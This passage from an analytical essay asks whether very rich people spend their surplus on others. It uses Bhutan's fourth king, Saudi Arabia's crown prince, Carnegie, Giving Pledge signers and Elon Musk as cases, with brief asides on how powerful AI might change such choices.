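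The king also had a selfish reason to share power. Neighbouring Sikkim lost its monarchy when India absorbed it in 1975. Nepal's king gave up absolute rule in 1990 after large protests, and the country became a republic in 2008. Times Higher Education repeats a story that Jigme Singye Wangchuck once told a visiting journalist that history had been unkind to kings. In 2005 he asked the crowd why Bhutan should wait for a revolution. By moving early he kept the throne for his family, and his son is still king, with considerable influence.

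Prudence can explain why the fourth king shared power, but not why he gave up so much of it so soon. He retired 14 years before his own constitution would have required it, when he was popular and had no visible rival. In the 1995 interview he said it was "not safe" for one person to hold so much power, although he also defended monarchy as the best system for Bhutan. I think we should take him roughly at his word. He may have thought that a good king was best for the country, but that nobody could guarantee that the next king would be good.

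The fourth king stopped wanting more comfort very early. He lived in a log cottage, and his four wives, who were sisters, had separate homes nearby. He borrowed his mother's palace for state functions with foreign guests. Throughout his reign he pursued economic development, national independence and the survival of Bhutan's Buddhist culture. His best-known phrase is "Gross National Happiness", which he proposed as a better aim than national income. His government officially justified the worst thing it did as protecting the culture.

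### The people who left southern Bhutan

Ethnic Nepalis, most of them Hindus, had been moving into southern Bhutan since the nineteenth century, and many qualified for citizenship under a 1958 law. By the late 1970s, the northern Buddhist elite had come to see the Nepalis' numbers and influence as a threat. New laws in 1977 and 1985 made citizenship harder to get.

Human Rights Watch's report *Last Hope*, based partly on interviews in the refugee camps, explains how officials applied the 1985 law. In 1988 they held a census only in the south. To count as a citizen, an ethnic Nepali had to produce a record, such as a tax receipt, proving residence in 1958. Officials rejected receipts from 1957 or 1959 and ignored citizenship cards that the government had issued after the previous census. A farmer who had kept thirty years of papers but lost those for 1958 could therefore be classed as an illegal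 immigrant. In January 1989 the king decreed that all citizens must follow the northern code of dress and etiquette, and a month later the government removed Nepali from the schools.

Large demonstrations followed in the autumn of 1990. The authorities arrested thousands of people, tortured many, and closed the southern schools. They released some prisoners on condition that they leave the country, and soldiers pressed families to sign "voluntary migration forms". One young man recalled that an official photographing his family told him to smile and show his teeth, so that the family would seem happy to go. By 2007, about 106,000 refugees were living in camps in Nepal, including children born there. Human Rights Watch (2007) put the number expelled at one-sixth of Bhutan's population.

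The government, by contrast, held that most of these people were illegal immigrants who endangered Bhutan's survival as a distinct culture, and that most of those in the camps had left willingly and renounced their citizenship. Mathou's account is similar. He points to the political upheaval in Sikkim and Nepali militancy across the Indian border, and suggests that national unity probably required cultural integration. He also reports that the king restrained conservatives who wanted harsher measures. The king certainly pardoned some ethnic Nepalis accused of "anti-national" acts, and members of the assembly criticised him for it.

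The fear had some basis, and some of the protests were violent. But officials looking only for illegal immigrants would have had no reason to reject the government's own citizenship cards, and a signature given to avoid prison is little evidence of consent. The king may have been milder than the men around him, but he held absolute power until 1998 and could have stopped the expulsions or let people return. The Sikkim Project notes that some fifteen rounds of talks between Bhutan and Nepal did not bring back a single refugee. Most of them eventually settled in the United States and other distant countries.

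Handing over power did not help the ethnic Nepalis much. A 2005 census classed 13 percent of Bhutan's remaining permanent residents as non-nationals, and the refugees could not vote in the elections. Since the assembly had objected even to the king's pardons, giving it power in 1988 instead of 1998 would probably not have protected them. France's elected parliament likewise did little for people in its Congo colony, who could not vote for it.

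### What the Saudi crown prince promised and delivered

Mohammed bin Salman was 29 when his father became king in January 2015 and made him defence minister. In June 2017 he replaced an older cousin as crown prince. Senior Saudi princes had shared power for decades, each with his own ministry or armed force, but he took control of nearly all of it and is now the country's de facto ruler. His main programme, Vision 2030, dates from April 2016. Gulf Times' *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue* (2026) describes it as an ambitious plan to diversify the economy and rely less on oil. The table compares some of his government's goals with the results.

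| Goal | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Women taking part in the labour force | from 22 to 30 percent by 2030 | about 35 percent in 2024 |
| Unemployment among Saudis | from 11.6 to 7 percent by 2030 | 7 percent at the end of 2024 |
| Government revenue from sources other than oil | from 163 billion riyals to 1 trillion by 2030 | about 500 billion in 2024 |
| War in Yemen, from March 2015 | restore the government that the Houthi movement had driven out of the capital | Houthis still attacking Saudi Arabia in 2026 |
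| The Line | a city 170 km long for 9 million people | work at a standstill in October 2026 |

The social reforms improved life for millions of people. The government took away the religious police's power of arrest in 2016, and in 2018 it reopened cinemas and let women drive. In 2019 it allowed adult women to get a passport without a male guardian's consent. The reforms also weakened the clergy, who could have been the prince's rivals. Frederick II's religious toleration similarly helped his subjects without reducing his power.

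In May 2018, a few weeks before women could legally drive, the authorities arrested several of the women who had campaigned for that right. The arrests make more sense if the prince wanted women to drive but also wanted Saudis to see every reform as a gift from their ruler. In November 2017, he had detained several hundred princes, ministers and businessmen, many of them in a luxury hotel, and the government said it had recovered more than $100 billion in corruption settlements. There was plenty of corruption to punish, but the government held no public trials, and the prince also used the purge to remove the cousin who commanded the National Guard.

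On 2 October 2018, Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi inside the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. In February 2021 the US government released an intelligence assessment that the crown prince had approved an operation to capture or kill him. The analysts based this on three facts: the crown prince controlled decisions in the kingdom, seven of his bodyguards were on the team, and he supported violent measures against dissidents abroad. They published no direct evidence of an order. He denies giving one, though in 2019 he accepted responsibility for the killing as the country's leader. His bodyguards are very unlikely to have flown to Istanbul without his approval, but "capture or kill" leaves open whether he meant Khashoggi to die.

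The war in Yemen, which the prince began two months after becoming defence minister, did far more damage. The United Nations Development Programme estimated that the war would cause 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021, about 60 percent of them from hunger, disease and other indirect causes. All sides share the blame for these deaths, but Saudi Arabia led the bombing campaign and restricted imports into a country that bought most of its food abroad. A truce in April 2022 stopped most of the fighting. Saudi Arabia achieved almost none of its aims in the war.

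### Luxuries, Neom and the shortage of money

Unlike the king of Bhutan, Mohammed bin Salman enjoys luxury. According to press reports, he bought a yacht for about $550 million and a French château for about $300 million in 2015. In 2017 he was reportedly the real buyer of *Salvator Mundi*, a painting attributed to Leonardo da Vinci that cost $450 million, though Saudi officials said it was for a museum in Abu Dhabi. In a 2018 television interview, he said he was a rich man and not Gandhi, and that he spent at least 51 percent of his personal income on other people.

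Together these three purchases come to 1.3 billion dollars. In 2017 he announced Neom, a region of new cities on the Red Sea coast, with a budget of 500 billion. The purchases equal about a quarter of 1 percent of that budget, and less than 3 percent of the roughly 50 billion that Neom had reportedly spent by 2025. His spending on luxuries, though large, levelled off far below his spending on building.

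The centrepiece of Neom was The Line, a planned pair of parallel walls of mirrored skyscrapers, 500 metres high and running 170 kilometres inland through the desert. Lrytas' *Ambicingiausias pasaulio miesto projektas pakibo ant plauko* (2026) compares its intended population to New York's. People already lived on some of the land. In April 2020 security forces shot dead a member of the Huwaitat tribe who had refused to leave his home. The authorities said he had fired first, and a court later sentenced three of his fellow tribesmen to death.

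By 2024, planners reportedly expected to finish only 2.4 kilometres of The Line by 2030, or 1.4 percent of its full length. In April 2026 the head of the Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund that owns Neom, confirmed that The Line was no longer a priority. Hochwarth (2026), in *The Line wird immer kleiner*, blames the standstill on cost, engineering and politics. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had indefinitely shelved a 2.5-billion-dollar World Cup stadium planned for high up inside The Line. The government has also suspended the Mukaab, a giant cube-shaped skyscraper in Riyadh.

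No court or parliament stopped any of this. The prince chairs the fund, which holds more than 900 billion dollars. An internal audit reportedly put the cost of completing Neom at 8.8 trillion dollars, nearly ten times the fund's assets. The audit also reportedly found that managers had hidden rising costs behind unrealistic income forecasts, much as Mao's officials reported grain that did not exist. Then a war involving Iran disrupted energy shipments and damaged infrastructure. The government now expects the economy to shrink by 3.6 percent in 2026, with a larger deficit than planned. Since 2025 the fund has been moving towards investments that pay off sooner.

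The prince's defenders regard the retreat as a strength. Shihabi (2026), in *From Neom to wartime logistics, Saudi Arabia has learned to pivot*, argues that the kingdom scaled Neom back decisively, without treating the original plan as sacred. The argument has some merit, because Mao went back to a failing policy in 1959, while the prince has mostly stopped paying for one. But he took years to do so, and the head of the fund still denied in April that he had cancelled anything.

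Mohammed bin Salman ran short of money, and engineers could not make The Line cheap enough. Nothing suggests that he had grown tired of monuments. An AI that gave him honest estimates might have persuaded him to drop The Line in 2021, but one that made construction a hundred times cheaper would have cut Neom's cost to 88 billion dollars, which his fund could have paid.

### Forecasts about the king

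Bhutan's handover is an exception to the best-known theory, the "king's dilemma", which the American political scientist Samuel Huntington described in 1968. A king who wants to modernise has to concentrate power, but modernisation produces educated people who want a share of it. If he blocks them, he risks a revolt. Huntington concluded that an absolute monarchy could almost never become an electoral democracy peacefully.

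The forecast failed in Bhutan, although it fits Nepal much better. *Why Monarchy Persists in Small States*, by Corbett, Veenendaal and Ugyel, argues that size explains the exceptions. In a very small country the ruler is a familiar figure, and few of his subjects are likely to want more radical change than he does. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the event, and the ethnic Nepalis of southern Bhutan did want more radical change.

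Mathou, a specialist who admired the king, did better in 1999, when he described the election of ministers as a possible prelude to further reform. But he still underestimated how far the king would go. He advised readers not to expect a Western-style prime minister, and Bhutan had one nine years later.

The king's words turned out to be a good guide to how he would use his power. At his coronation in 1974 he told his people not to leave everything to the government, as The Bhutanese's *His Majesty the Fourth Druk Gyalpo’s Coronation Address in 1974* records, though almost any new ruler might have said that. His later remarks were more unusual. The Los Angeles Times' *Bhutanese King Modernizes With Caution*, published about three months before the 1998 edict, quotes him as saying that Bhutan could not rely on always having "a wise king". By then he had been moving decisions to local councils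 for about twenty years, which was consistent with the remark.

Such portraits gave readers almost no idea of what had happened in the south. The 1995 article mentions ethnic Nepalis only as people whom the king had pardoned, and the 1998 article doesn't mention them at all. The clearest warnings before the expulsions were the citizenship laws of 1977 and 1985. Someone who read them closely could have predicted discrimination and, after the 1988 census, probably expulsions too.

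### Forecasts about the crown prince

On 2 December 2015 the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence agency, gave journalists a memo on Saudi Arabia. According to DW's *German spy agency condemns Saudi policies* (2015), the agency wrote that an "impulsive policy of intervention" had replaced the caution of older princes, and that Mohammed bin Salman was endangering relations with friendly neighbours. It also warned that he might overreach while trying to secure the succession and could antagonise the rest of the royal family. Soon afterwards The Independent highlighted the memo's portrayal of him as a political gambler.

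The German government publicly disowned the memo the next day, and an agency spokesman denied that it was a warning. The memo was nevertheless right about foreign policy. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia and three other Arab states cut off Qatar, a neighbour and formal ally, for three and a half years. That November the Lebanese prime minister, Saad Hariri, announced his resignation while in Riyadh, where Saudi officials were apparently holding him. He withdrew his resignation after returning to Lebanon.

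The warning about the succession is harder to judge. The prince antagonised his relatives, but he defeated them and became crown prince. The agency also did not foresee that he would become more cautious, agreeing to the truce in Yemen and restoring relations with Iran in 2023. Some of what it got right was easy to predict, since the war in Yemen was already eight months old. DW's *Berlin rejects BND Saudi critique* (2015) reported nearly 5,000 deaths by then.

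Many Western journalists were much more hopeful in 2017. The best-known example is Thomas Friedman's November column in the *New York Times*, written after he interviewed the prince in Riyadh. He called the reforms Saudi Arabia's own Arab Spring, led from the top, though he also wrote that only a fool would predict their success. The optimists were largely right about social life, and women entered the workforce faster than even the government had planned, but any who expected political freedom to follow were wrong.

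They could have known better at the time. When the column appeared, the authorities had already arrested dozens of clerics and writers and were holding several hundred members of the elite without trial. Khashoggi had left the country that year, and in September he wrote in the *Washington Post* that Saudi Arabia had not always been so repressive but was now unbearable.

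## Carnegie, the Giving Pledge and today's billionaires: what was spent, given and kept

Unlike an absolute monarch, a billionaire cannot tax or conscript people, but also needs no army or court to keep a fortune and can spend nearly all of it on anything. Private fortunes are therefore a more direct test than royal budgets of the argument that a rich enough person will spend almost everything on others. The steel manufacturer Andrew Carnegie is a useful first case because, before he was very rich, he privately wrote down what he meant to do with his money.

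### Carnegie's memo and his life

Carnegie was the son of a poor Scottish weaver. His family moved to Pennsylvania when he was 12, and by 33 he had an income of $50,000 a year from railways, bridges and iron. In *Carnegie's Memo to Self*, written in December 1868, he resolved to secure that income within two years and never try to earn more. He planned to give away each year's surplus and leave business at 35. He would then study at Oxford for about three years, buy control of a London newspaper and take part in public life, especially on education and the condition of the poor. He thought no idol was more debasing than money, and feared that many more years of thinking about it would degrade him permanently. According to Milestone Documents' *Andrew Carnegie*, he kept the memo for the rest of his life.

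Carnegie did not keep to his timetable. He went into steel in the 1870s and stayed until 1901, when, at 65, he sold his company to the banker J. P. Morgan for $480 million. His share was about $225 million in bonds, which paid 5 percent, or about $11 million a year. That was about 225 times the income he had once set as his limit, and prices had fallen since.

In 1889, while still making money, Carnegie published the essay now known as *The Gospel of Wealth*. It argued that a rich man should live modestly, provide moderately for his family, and hold the rest in trust, to spend on the community during his lifetime. "The man who dies thus rich dies disgraced," he wrote. He also thought the rich man should choose how to spend the money, because he would do it better than the poor could. He expected that money paid out in small sums would mostly go on indulgence, so in his view a library was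 a better use of a steelworks' profits than higher wages.

Three years later, his company demanded wage cuts at its works in Homestead, near Pittsburgh, and set out to break the union. Carnegie had defended workers' right to form unions in 1886, but now he wrote from Britain promising his partner Henry Clay Frick full support. Frick locked the workers out and sent for 300 armed guards. At least ten people died when the workers and guards fought on 6 July 1892. The union collapsed, and the company's annual profits rose from about $4 million that year to $40 million in 1900. Carnegie wrote in *Autobiography of Andrew Carnegie* that nothing else in his life had wounded him so deeply, and stressed that he had been in the Scottish Highlands at the time, but he never restored the union.

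By his death in 1919, Carnegie had given away about $350 million, roughly 90 percent of his fortune. He paid for more than 2,500 libraries and founded institutions for research, teachers' pensions and international peace. In 1911, finding that he could not give the money away fast enough himself, he put most of what remained into a foundation. He had a Scottish castle and a 64-room house in New York, but these took only a small part of his fortune.

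In the memo, Carnegie correctly predicted that he would give his surplus away and which causes would attract him. He made friends with writers and bought several British newspapers, much as he had planned. He did not foresee how much more money he would want first, or how far he would go against his own workers to get it. The one good clue in the memo was his remark that he must "push inordinately" whatever he took up, which was a reason to doubt that he could stop at $50,000 a year.

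Judged only by the total he gave, Carnegie may have been right to keep making money, since an income of $50,000 could never have paid for all those libraries. But part of the extra money came from men at Homestead who worked twelve-hour days for lower wages, and nobody asked them whether they would rather have had higher pay or a library.

### What the Giving Pledge asks for

In 2010 the investor Warren Buffett, the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and his then wife, Melinda French Gates, began asking other billionaires to make a promise similar to Carnegie's. Signers of the Giving Pledge commit most of their wealth to charitable causes, during their lives or in their wills. The pledge's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this as a moral commitment with no legal force. Nobody checks whether signers keep it, and they can count gifts to foundations they control.

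In *My Philanthropic Pledge*, Buffett (2010) promised to give away more than 99 percent of his wealth. He added that he and his family would give up nothing they needed or wanted, because spending more than 1 percent on themselves would not make them any happier. This is very close to the diminishing-returns argument, which described Buffett well. He continued to live in the Omaha house he had bought in 1958.

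The political scientist Hans Peter Schmitz studied the letters in which Giving Pledge signers explain why they joined. The most common reason was that they felt obliged to give out of gratitude to society and family. Some also said that they feared a large inheritance would harm their children, that they enjoyed giving, or that they had no better use for the money. Since the signers wrote these letters for publication, they probably left out less flattering motives. Melinda Gates acknowledged in an interview that some people join "because it looks good", as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported.

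### What the first signers have given

Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) made the fullest count of signers' giving in *The Giving Pledge at 15*. They took each signer's wealth from Forbes and added up the gifts they could find in foundations' tax returns, press reports and donors' own announcements. They then divided each signer's gifts by the sum of those gifts and the signer's remaining wealth, so someone who had given away $2 billion and still had $8 billion would score 20 percent.

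| Group of American signers (couples and families count once) | Result by mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| 57 who signed in 2010 | 32 still billionaires, 11 alive but no longer billionaires, 14 dead |
| The 32 who were still billionaires | had given 17.8 percent; wealth up 283 percent since 2010, or 166 percent after inflation |
| Those among the 32 who had given at least half | one couple, Laura and John Arnold |
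| 22 who had died, whenever they signed | had given 43 percent on average, including bequests; 8 had given at least half |

Collins and colleagues work for the Institute for Policy Studies, which campaigns for higher taxes on wealth, and they call the pledge "unfulfillable". Some of their figures are inconsistent. They value the estates of the 14 dead signers from 2010 at $59 billion but those of all 22 dead signers at only $43.4 billion. Their figures also omit many anonymous gifts, which makes signers look less generous than they are. Still, the main finding is probably right, because the missing gifts would have to be enormous to raise 17.8 percent to the pledged 50 percent.

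The pledge's interim head, Taryn Jensen, replied to critics in 2026 that many signers had already met their commitments and others were working towards them. The second claim is fair, since a living signer who plans to give by will has not broken the promise. The first is hard to reconcile with the count. French Gates was more candid, telling *Wired* that she wished the pledge had been more successful, according to the New York Post (2026). The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) reports that even Chuck Collins doesn't want the pledge to shut down.

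The figures are low partly because the fortunes grew so fast. A rise of 283 percent over 15 years is about 9.4 percent a year. At that rate, a signer with $10 billion has to give away $940 million a year to keep the fortune from growing. Only 3 of the 32 had less money in 2025 than when they signed.

The share of his fortune that Buffett gave away depends on how it is measured. He died on 1 December 2026, leaving about $157.5 billion after giving away at least $66 billion, according to Hanson (2026), in *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?*. By the method of Collins and colleagues, he had given away about 30 percent. But he owned about 475,000 of his company's main class of shares in 2006 and 182,140 at his death, so he had given away about 62 percent of his stake. The first figure is lower because the method values each gift at the price on the day he made it, while the shares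 he kept went on rising, and this makes people who give early look less generous than they were.

The total also depends heavily on a few people. Collins and colleagues estimate that the 2010 signers have given $206 billion. Buffett gave about $55 billion of that, and Gates and French Gates gave $58 billion, so more than half came from three people.

About 80 percent of the $206 billion went to the donors' own foundations, which need not spend it soon. In 2023 the foundations of the living 2010 signers paid out a median of 9.2 percent of their assets, well above the 5 percent that American law requires. The hotel heir Barron Hilton more than met his pledge by giving 77 percent of his fortune, mostly to a foundation his father had started, but that foundation made grants of $280 million in 2023, or about 4 percent of its $7.1 billion.

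### Large givers and people who left

Some very rich people have given on the scale that the diminishing-returns argument predicts. Chuck Feeney, who made $8 billion from duty-free shops, gave all of it away before he died in 2023 and spent his last years in a modest apartment. The novelist MacKenzie Scott received a large stake in Amazon when she divorced its founder, Jeff Bezos, in 2019, and promised that year to keep giving "until the safe is empty". She gave $7.2 billion in 2025 alone, more than Bezos has given in his lifetime, according to *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026). Collins and colleagues found that she was the only Giving Pledge signer with more than a few billion dollars whose wealth had fallen since signing. She asks for little publicity and mostly lets charities decide how to use the money, so prestige seems an unlikely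 motive.

Even a person who has firmly decided to give away a fortune can find it hard to do so. In May 2025 Gates, citing Carnegie's warning about dying rich, announced that he would give nearly all his remaining wealth to his foundation and close it in 2045. The foundation had $75 billion and he planned to add stock worth $107 billion, or $182 billion in all. Its director expected it to spend $9 to $10 billion a year. But at a 5 percent return after inflation, $182 billion would earn $9.1 billion in the first year, so at that rate of spending the foundation would still have most of the money in 2045. It would have to spend about $14.6 billion a year to run out on time.

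Buffett also kept his intention to give but changed the recipients. He first sent most of his gifts to the Gates Foundation. In 2024 he arranged for his three children to distribute the rest of his fortune after his death, and in July 2026 he stopped giving to the Gates Foundation. *Warren Buffett changed the giving plan for his $160 billion fortune twice* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how his children, who grew up expecting little money, now control where nearly all of it goes. In 2010 an observer could have predicted with some confidence that Buffett would give away almost everything, but not who would get it.

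Other signers have changed their minds. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, signed in 2019 and withdrew in 2024, according to Newser's *Billionaires Are Starting to Cool to the Giving Pledge*. Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, announced in 2025 that he was "amending" his pledge to fund his own research institute and profit-making ventures. The investor Peter Thiel, who never signed, has urged about a dozen signers to withdraw. More than a hundred billionaires joined in the first five years and only a few dozen in the last five (Shibu, 2026, *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows*).

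Thiel objects that the money will go to left-wing charities, and his allies argue that building companies is the real way to give back. The economist Tyler Cowen also thinks the departures are good news. A successful company can do more good than a badly run charity, but the allies' argument is convenient for founders because it lets them keep all their shares.

Signing the pledge is therefore a rather weak predictor of giving. The investor George Soros never signed, yet he has given away an estimated 76 percent of his fortune (Lake 2026, *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*). A better predictor is whether someone is already giving money away faster than their fortune grows.

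### Where billionaires' income goes

Billionaires who sign public promises to give are probably more generous than those who don't, and only about 13 percent of American billionaires have signed. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly estimate that billionaires as a whole give away 6 percent of what their wealth could earn each year after inflation. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5 percent return after inflation, they could give away $800 billion a year without touching their capital, and they give away around $50 billion.

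Newer figures don't change the answer much. Forbes counted 3,028 billionaires with $16.1 trillion in 2025, and more than 3,400 billionaires in early 2026. If the average fortune stayed the same, they now have about $18 trillion and an income of $900 billion, and giving of $50 billion is 5.6 percent of that income. Giving may have risen too. Angelo cites the Chronicle of Philanthropy's finding that the largest American donors gave $22.4 billion in 2025, which was 35 percent more than the year before but well below the $38.9 billion of 2021. If giving worldwide also rose by 35 percent, it would be 7.5 percent of income.

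The assumed return matters more. The fortunes of the 32 original signers grew by about 6.7 percent a year after inflation, taxes, gifts and living costs. These signers did unusually well, because the group excludes anyone who dropped below a billion dollars. With a 6.7 percent return on $18 trillion, $50 billion in giving would be only 4 percent of income. Under any of these assumptions, billionaires give away between 4 and 8 percent of their income.

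Americans as a whole give around 2 percent of their after-tax income, so billionaires look more generous when giving is compared with income. The difference almost disappears when giving is compared with wealth. American individuals gave $392 billion in 2024, or about 0.24 percent of the roughly $165 trillion that households owned, while billionaires' $50 billion in giving is 0.31 percent of their $16 trillion. If people cared mainly about others once they had enough for themselves, billionaires should be giving a far larger share of their wealth than Americans as a whole.

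Nobody has good data on how much billionaires spend on themselves, but a rough estimate is possible. The average billionaire in 2025 had $5.3 billion, which at a 5 percent return brings in about $265 million a year. Suppose each spends $20 million a year on living, enough for several staffed houses and a private jet. Some spend much more. Bezos's yacht reportedly cost $500 million, though that was only about a quarter of 1 percent of his wealth. *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez, Yagan and Zucman, 2025) estimates that the 400 richest Americans paid about 24 percent of their income in tax. The table applies that rate to all billionaires, although many live in countries with lower taxes.

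| Use of an assumed income of $800 billion a year | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes, at the rate of the 400 richest Americans | 190 | 24 percent |
| Living costs, at a guessed $20 million each | 60 | 8 percent |
| Giving | 50 | 6 percent |
| Kept | 500 | 62 percent |

Even if the guess about living costs is too low by half, billionaires still keep more than half of their income. The argument's first prediction holds up well, because their spending on comfort has levelled off at a small fraction of what they could afford. Its second prediction, that the rest goes to other people, has mostly failed so far.

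### Why so much stays unspent

These figures fit Carroll's explanation that people want wealth for its own sake. In his model, the desire for more wealth levels off more slowly than the desire to consume more, so moderately rich people eventually spend nearly everything, while very rich people keep a larger share the richer they are.

*Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (Fagereng, Holm and colleagues, 2019), a study of Norwegian tax records, suggests a less deliberate explanation. Excluding gains in the value of what they already owned, richer households saved about the same share of their income as others. They got richer mainly because they kept shares and property that rose in value. Many billionaires may likewise have kept their companies without ever deciding to save hundreds of millions a year.

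But keeping shares is also a choice, because a founder who sells them gives up votes. In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give 99 percent of their shares to good causes. They put the shares into a private company they control, which says it has made grants of $7.2 billion. Their wealth grew by more than 4,000 percent between 2010 and 2025. Collins and colleagues report that the couple's company moved its grants away from racial justice and other liberal causes as Facebook's parent company dropped its diversity policies. Zuckerberg has kept control of his business and considerable freedom to change how the money is used.

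Some billionaires also seek political power. Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts (2023), in *Billionaire Politicians*, checked the careers of more than 2,000 people on the Forbes list and found that over 11 percent had held or sought political office. Those who did mostly sought powerful positions and often won. That rate is far higher than the general population's, and it leaves out people who only fund other candidates' campaigns. But it was much higher in autocracies than in democracies, and in an autocracy a rich person may need office to protect a fortune, or may have made the fortune through office. The figure therefore doesn't show that 11 percent of billionaires want power for its own sake.

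Michael Bloomberg, who made his money selling financial data, could run for president on a small fraction of his fortune. After three terms as mayor of New York, he spent over $1 billion, less than 2 percent of his wealth, on a campaign that lasted about a hundred days in 2019–20. He has also signed the pledge and given away about twenty times what he spent on the campaign. Most billionaires spend little of their fortunes on politics, perhaps because money can buy only so many votes. Elon Musk has since spent on a larger scale.

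Research into longer life takes up even less. The biggest venture, Altos Labs, started in 2022 with $3 billion from investors who reportedly included Bezos. Armstrong co-founded another company working to reverse ageing. Ellison's foundation spent roughly $400 million on the biology of ageing, then stopped funding it in 2013. Even $10 billion on such research would be less than a tenth of 1 percent of billionaires' combined wealth. This spending is a poor measure of how much they want to live longer, because money can't yet buy extra decades. If Hall and Jones are right about health spending, billionaires might spend far more on a treatment that worked.

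### Giving at the end of life

Defenders of billionaires reply that figures for a single year are unfair, because people build up fortunes first and give them away later. Carnegie gave away most of his money after 65. Buffett's largest gift will come after his death, under a plan that sends all his remaining shares to four family foundations by the end of 2034. Estates can also take years to settle. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, died in 2018 with $20 billion, and Collins and colleagues could trace only about $3 billion in gifts. But in 2025 his estate put his basketball team up for sale and confirmed that he had directed the proceeds to philanthropy, so his score will probably rise a good deal.

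The reply has some force, but the record of signers who have died doesn't support it very well. Fewer than half of them had kept their promise to give away half their wealth. The banker David Rockefeller gave away only about a third, because he had put most of his estate in trusts for his children.

A rough estimate for American billionaires in general supports the same conclusion. They had about $6.8 trillion in 2025. If 2 percent of that changes hands through death each year, they leave about $136 billion, half of which is $68 billion. Yet all Americans left only about $46 billion to charity in 2024. The true gap could be smaller, because the billionaires who die may have smaller fortunes than average, and many leave everything to a spouse first.

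Late giving is also weaker evidence of generosity than giving in middle age. Someone who gives away $1 billion at 50 loses the use of it for decades, while someone who leaves it in a will gives up nothing they could have kept. The bequest shows that they preferred charity to their heirs or the tax office, but it is little evidence that they put other people before themselves.

Estate tax can even determine whether someone who signed the Giving Pledge leaves money to charity. Albert Lee Ueltschi, who made his fortune in pilot training, signed the pledge a month before he died in 2012. Although he had supported charities against blindness for years, his will left charity nothing if the United States had no estate tax when he died. Congress had restored the tax by then, so the charities received their money.

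Giving during life can have mixed motives too. At least 24 of the 57 original signers gave most of their donations to institutions they had founded, many of which carry their names. Naming a hospital after its donor needn't make the gift less useful. But a donor who cares most about recognition will fund whatever brings the most of it, and once there are enough hospitals, that may not be where the money is most useful.

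Some wealthy people give during their lifetimes. Feeney gave his money away while he could still have used it, and Scott is doing the same. Some younger heirs are pressing their parents to give faster, according to *Philanthropy leader at Warren Buffett and Bill Gates’ Giving Pledge says children* (Fore, 2026). But a larger number keep their money as long as they can and part with it only when they die. If a very capable AI could greatly extend its owner's life, most of those bequests might come much later, or not at all.

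## Elon Musk: long-held goals, political power and an AI company

Elon Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012, but he has put most of his money into his own companies. He runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026 made him the world's first trillionaire, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Burleigh (2026), in *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*, calculated that he could give every person on Earth $90 and still be the richest person, with $298 billion. SpaceX also owns xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Musk is therefore probably the closest case today to a near-unconstrained private person with his own AI.

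### Mars, electric cars and AI

In 2001 Musk wanted to land a small greenhouse on Mars as a philanthropic project to revive public interest in space, but he couldn't find a cheap enough rocket. In 2002 he founded SpaceX with the goal of colonising Mars (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026). He became Tesla's main investor in 2004, and two years later he published a plan for it to sell an expensive electric sports car, use the profits to develop a cheaper car, and then repeat the process. By his own account, he put all of the roughly $180 million he had made from the payments company PayPal into SpaceX, Tesla and a solar power firm. In 2010 he told a divorce court that he had run out of cash and was living on loans from friends.

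Musk later began to speak publicly about the dangers of AI. In 2014 he compared developing it to summoning a demon. In 2015 he gave $10 million for AI safety research and co-founded OpenAI, which went on to make ChatGPT.

Tesla eventually made money from its cars, and its targets now include a million humanoid robots and a million driverless taxis. Settling Mars could use up almost any amount of money. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s proposed pay package in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, reports that SpaceX's board granted Musk a billion extra shares, which become fully his only if the company reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and a million people live in a permanent colony on Mars. Roytburg also quotes the astrophysicist Paul Sutter, who thinks Musk's timetable for Mars isn't based on a real plan.

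Spending on AI has grown fastest. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its first years. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, SpaceX's AI division spent $7.7 billion, about 200 times as much, on equipment, mostly computer chips. SpaceX told investors that AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of the $28.5 trillion market it hopes to serve. Roytburg reads the company's filing as saying that all of this is for Mars, because a colony would need robots and local AI to run them. That may be true, but someone who only wanted to win the AI race would spend the money in much the same way.

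It is also unclear how much of this growth reflects Musk's concern for safety. When he started xAI in 2023, he argued that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would find humanity too interesting to harm. But according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the kind of document on training and testing that OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish.

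### Comforts, gifts and politics

Musk's spending on himself levelled off early. In 2020 he announced that he would own no house, sold his mansions in California, and moved into a small rented house near SpaceX's launch site in Texas. He still flies by private jet. The table compares some of his other spending, including spending by organisations he controls.

| Purpose | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
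| Houses in Texas for his children and their mothers | reportedly about $35 million | his own |
| Grants by the Musk Foundation in 2023 | $237 million | his foundation's |
| US elections of 2024 | about $290 million | mostly his own |
| Equipment for AI, January to March 2026 | $7.7 billion | SpaceX's |
| Purchase of Twitter in 2022 | $44 billion | his own, other investors' and lenders' |

At a 5 percent return, Musk's fortune in 2023 would have earned more than $11 billion, so his foundation's grants came to about 2 percent of that income. Billionaires as a group give away around 6 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to Musk because it leaves out the $5.7 billion in Tesla shares he had given to charity in 2021. But his foundation's 2023 grants were about $420 million below the legal minimum, though foundations may make up a shortfall the following year.

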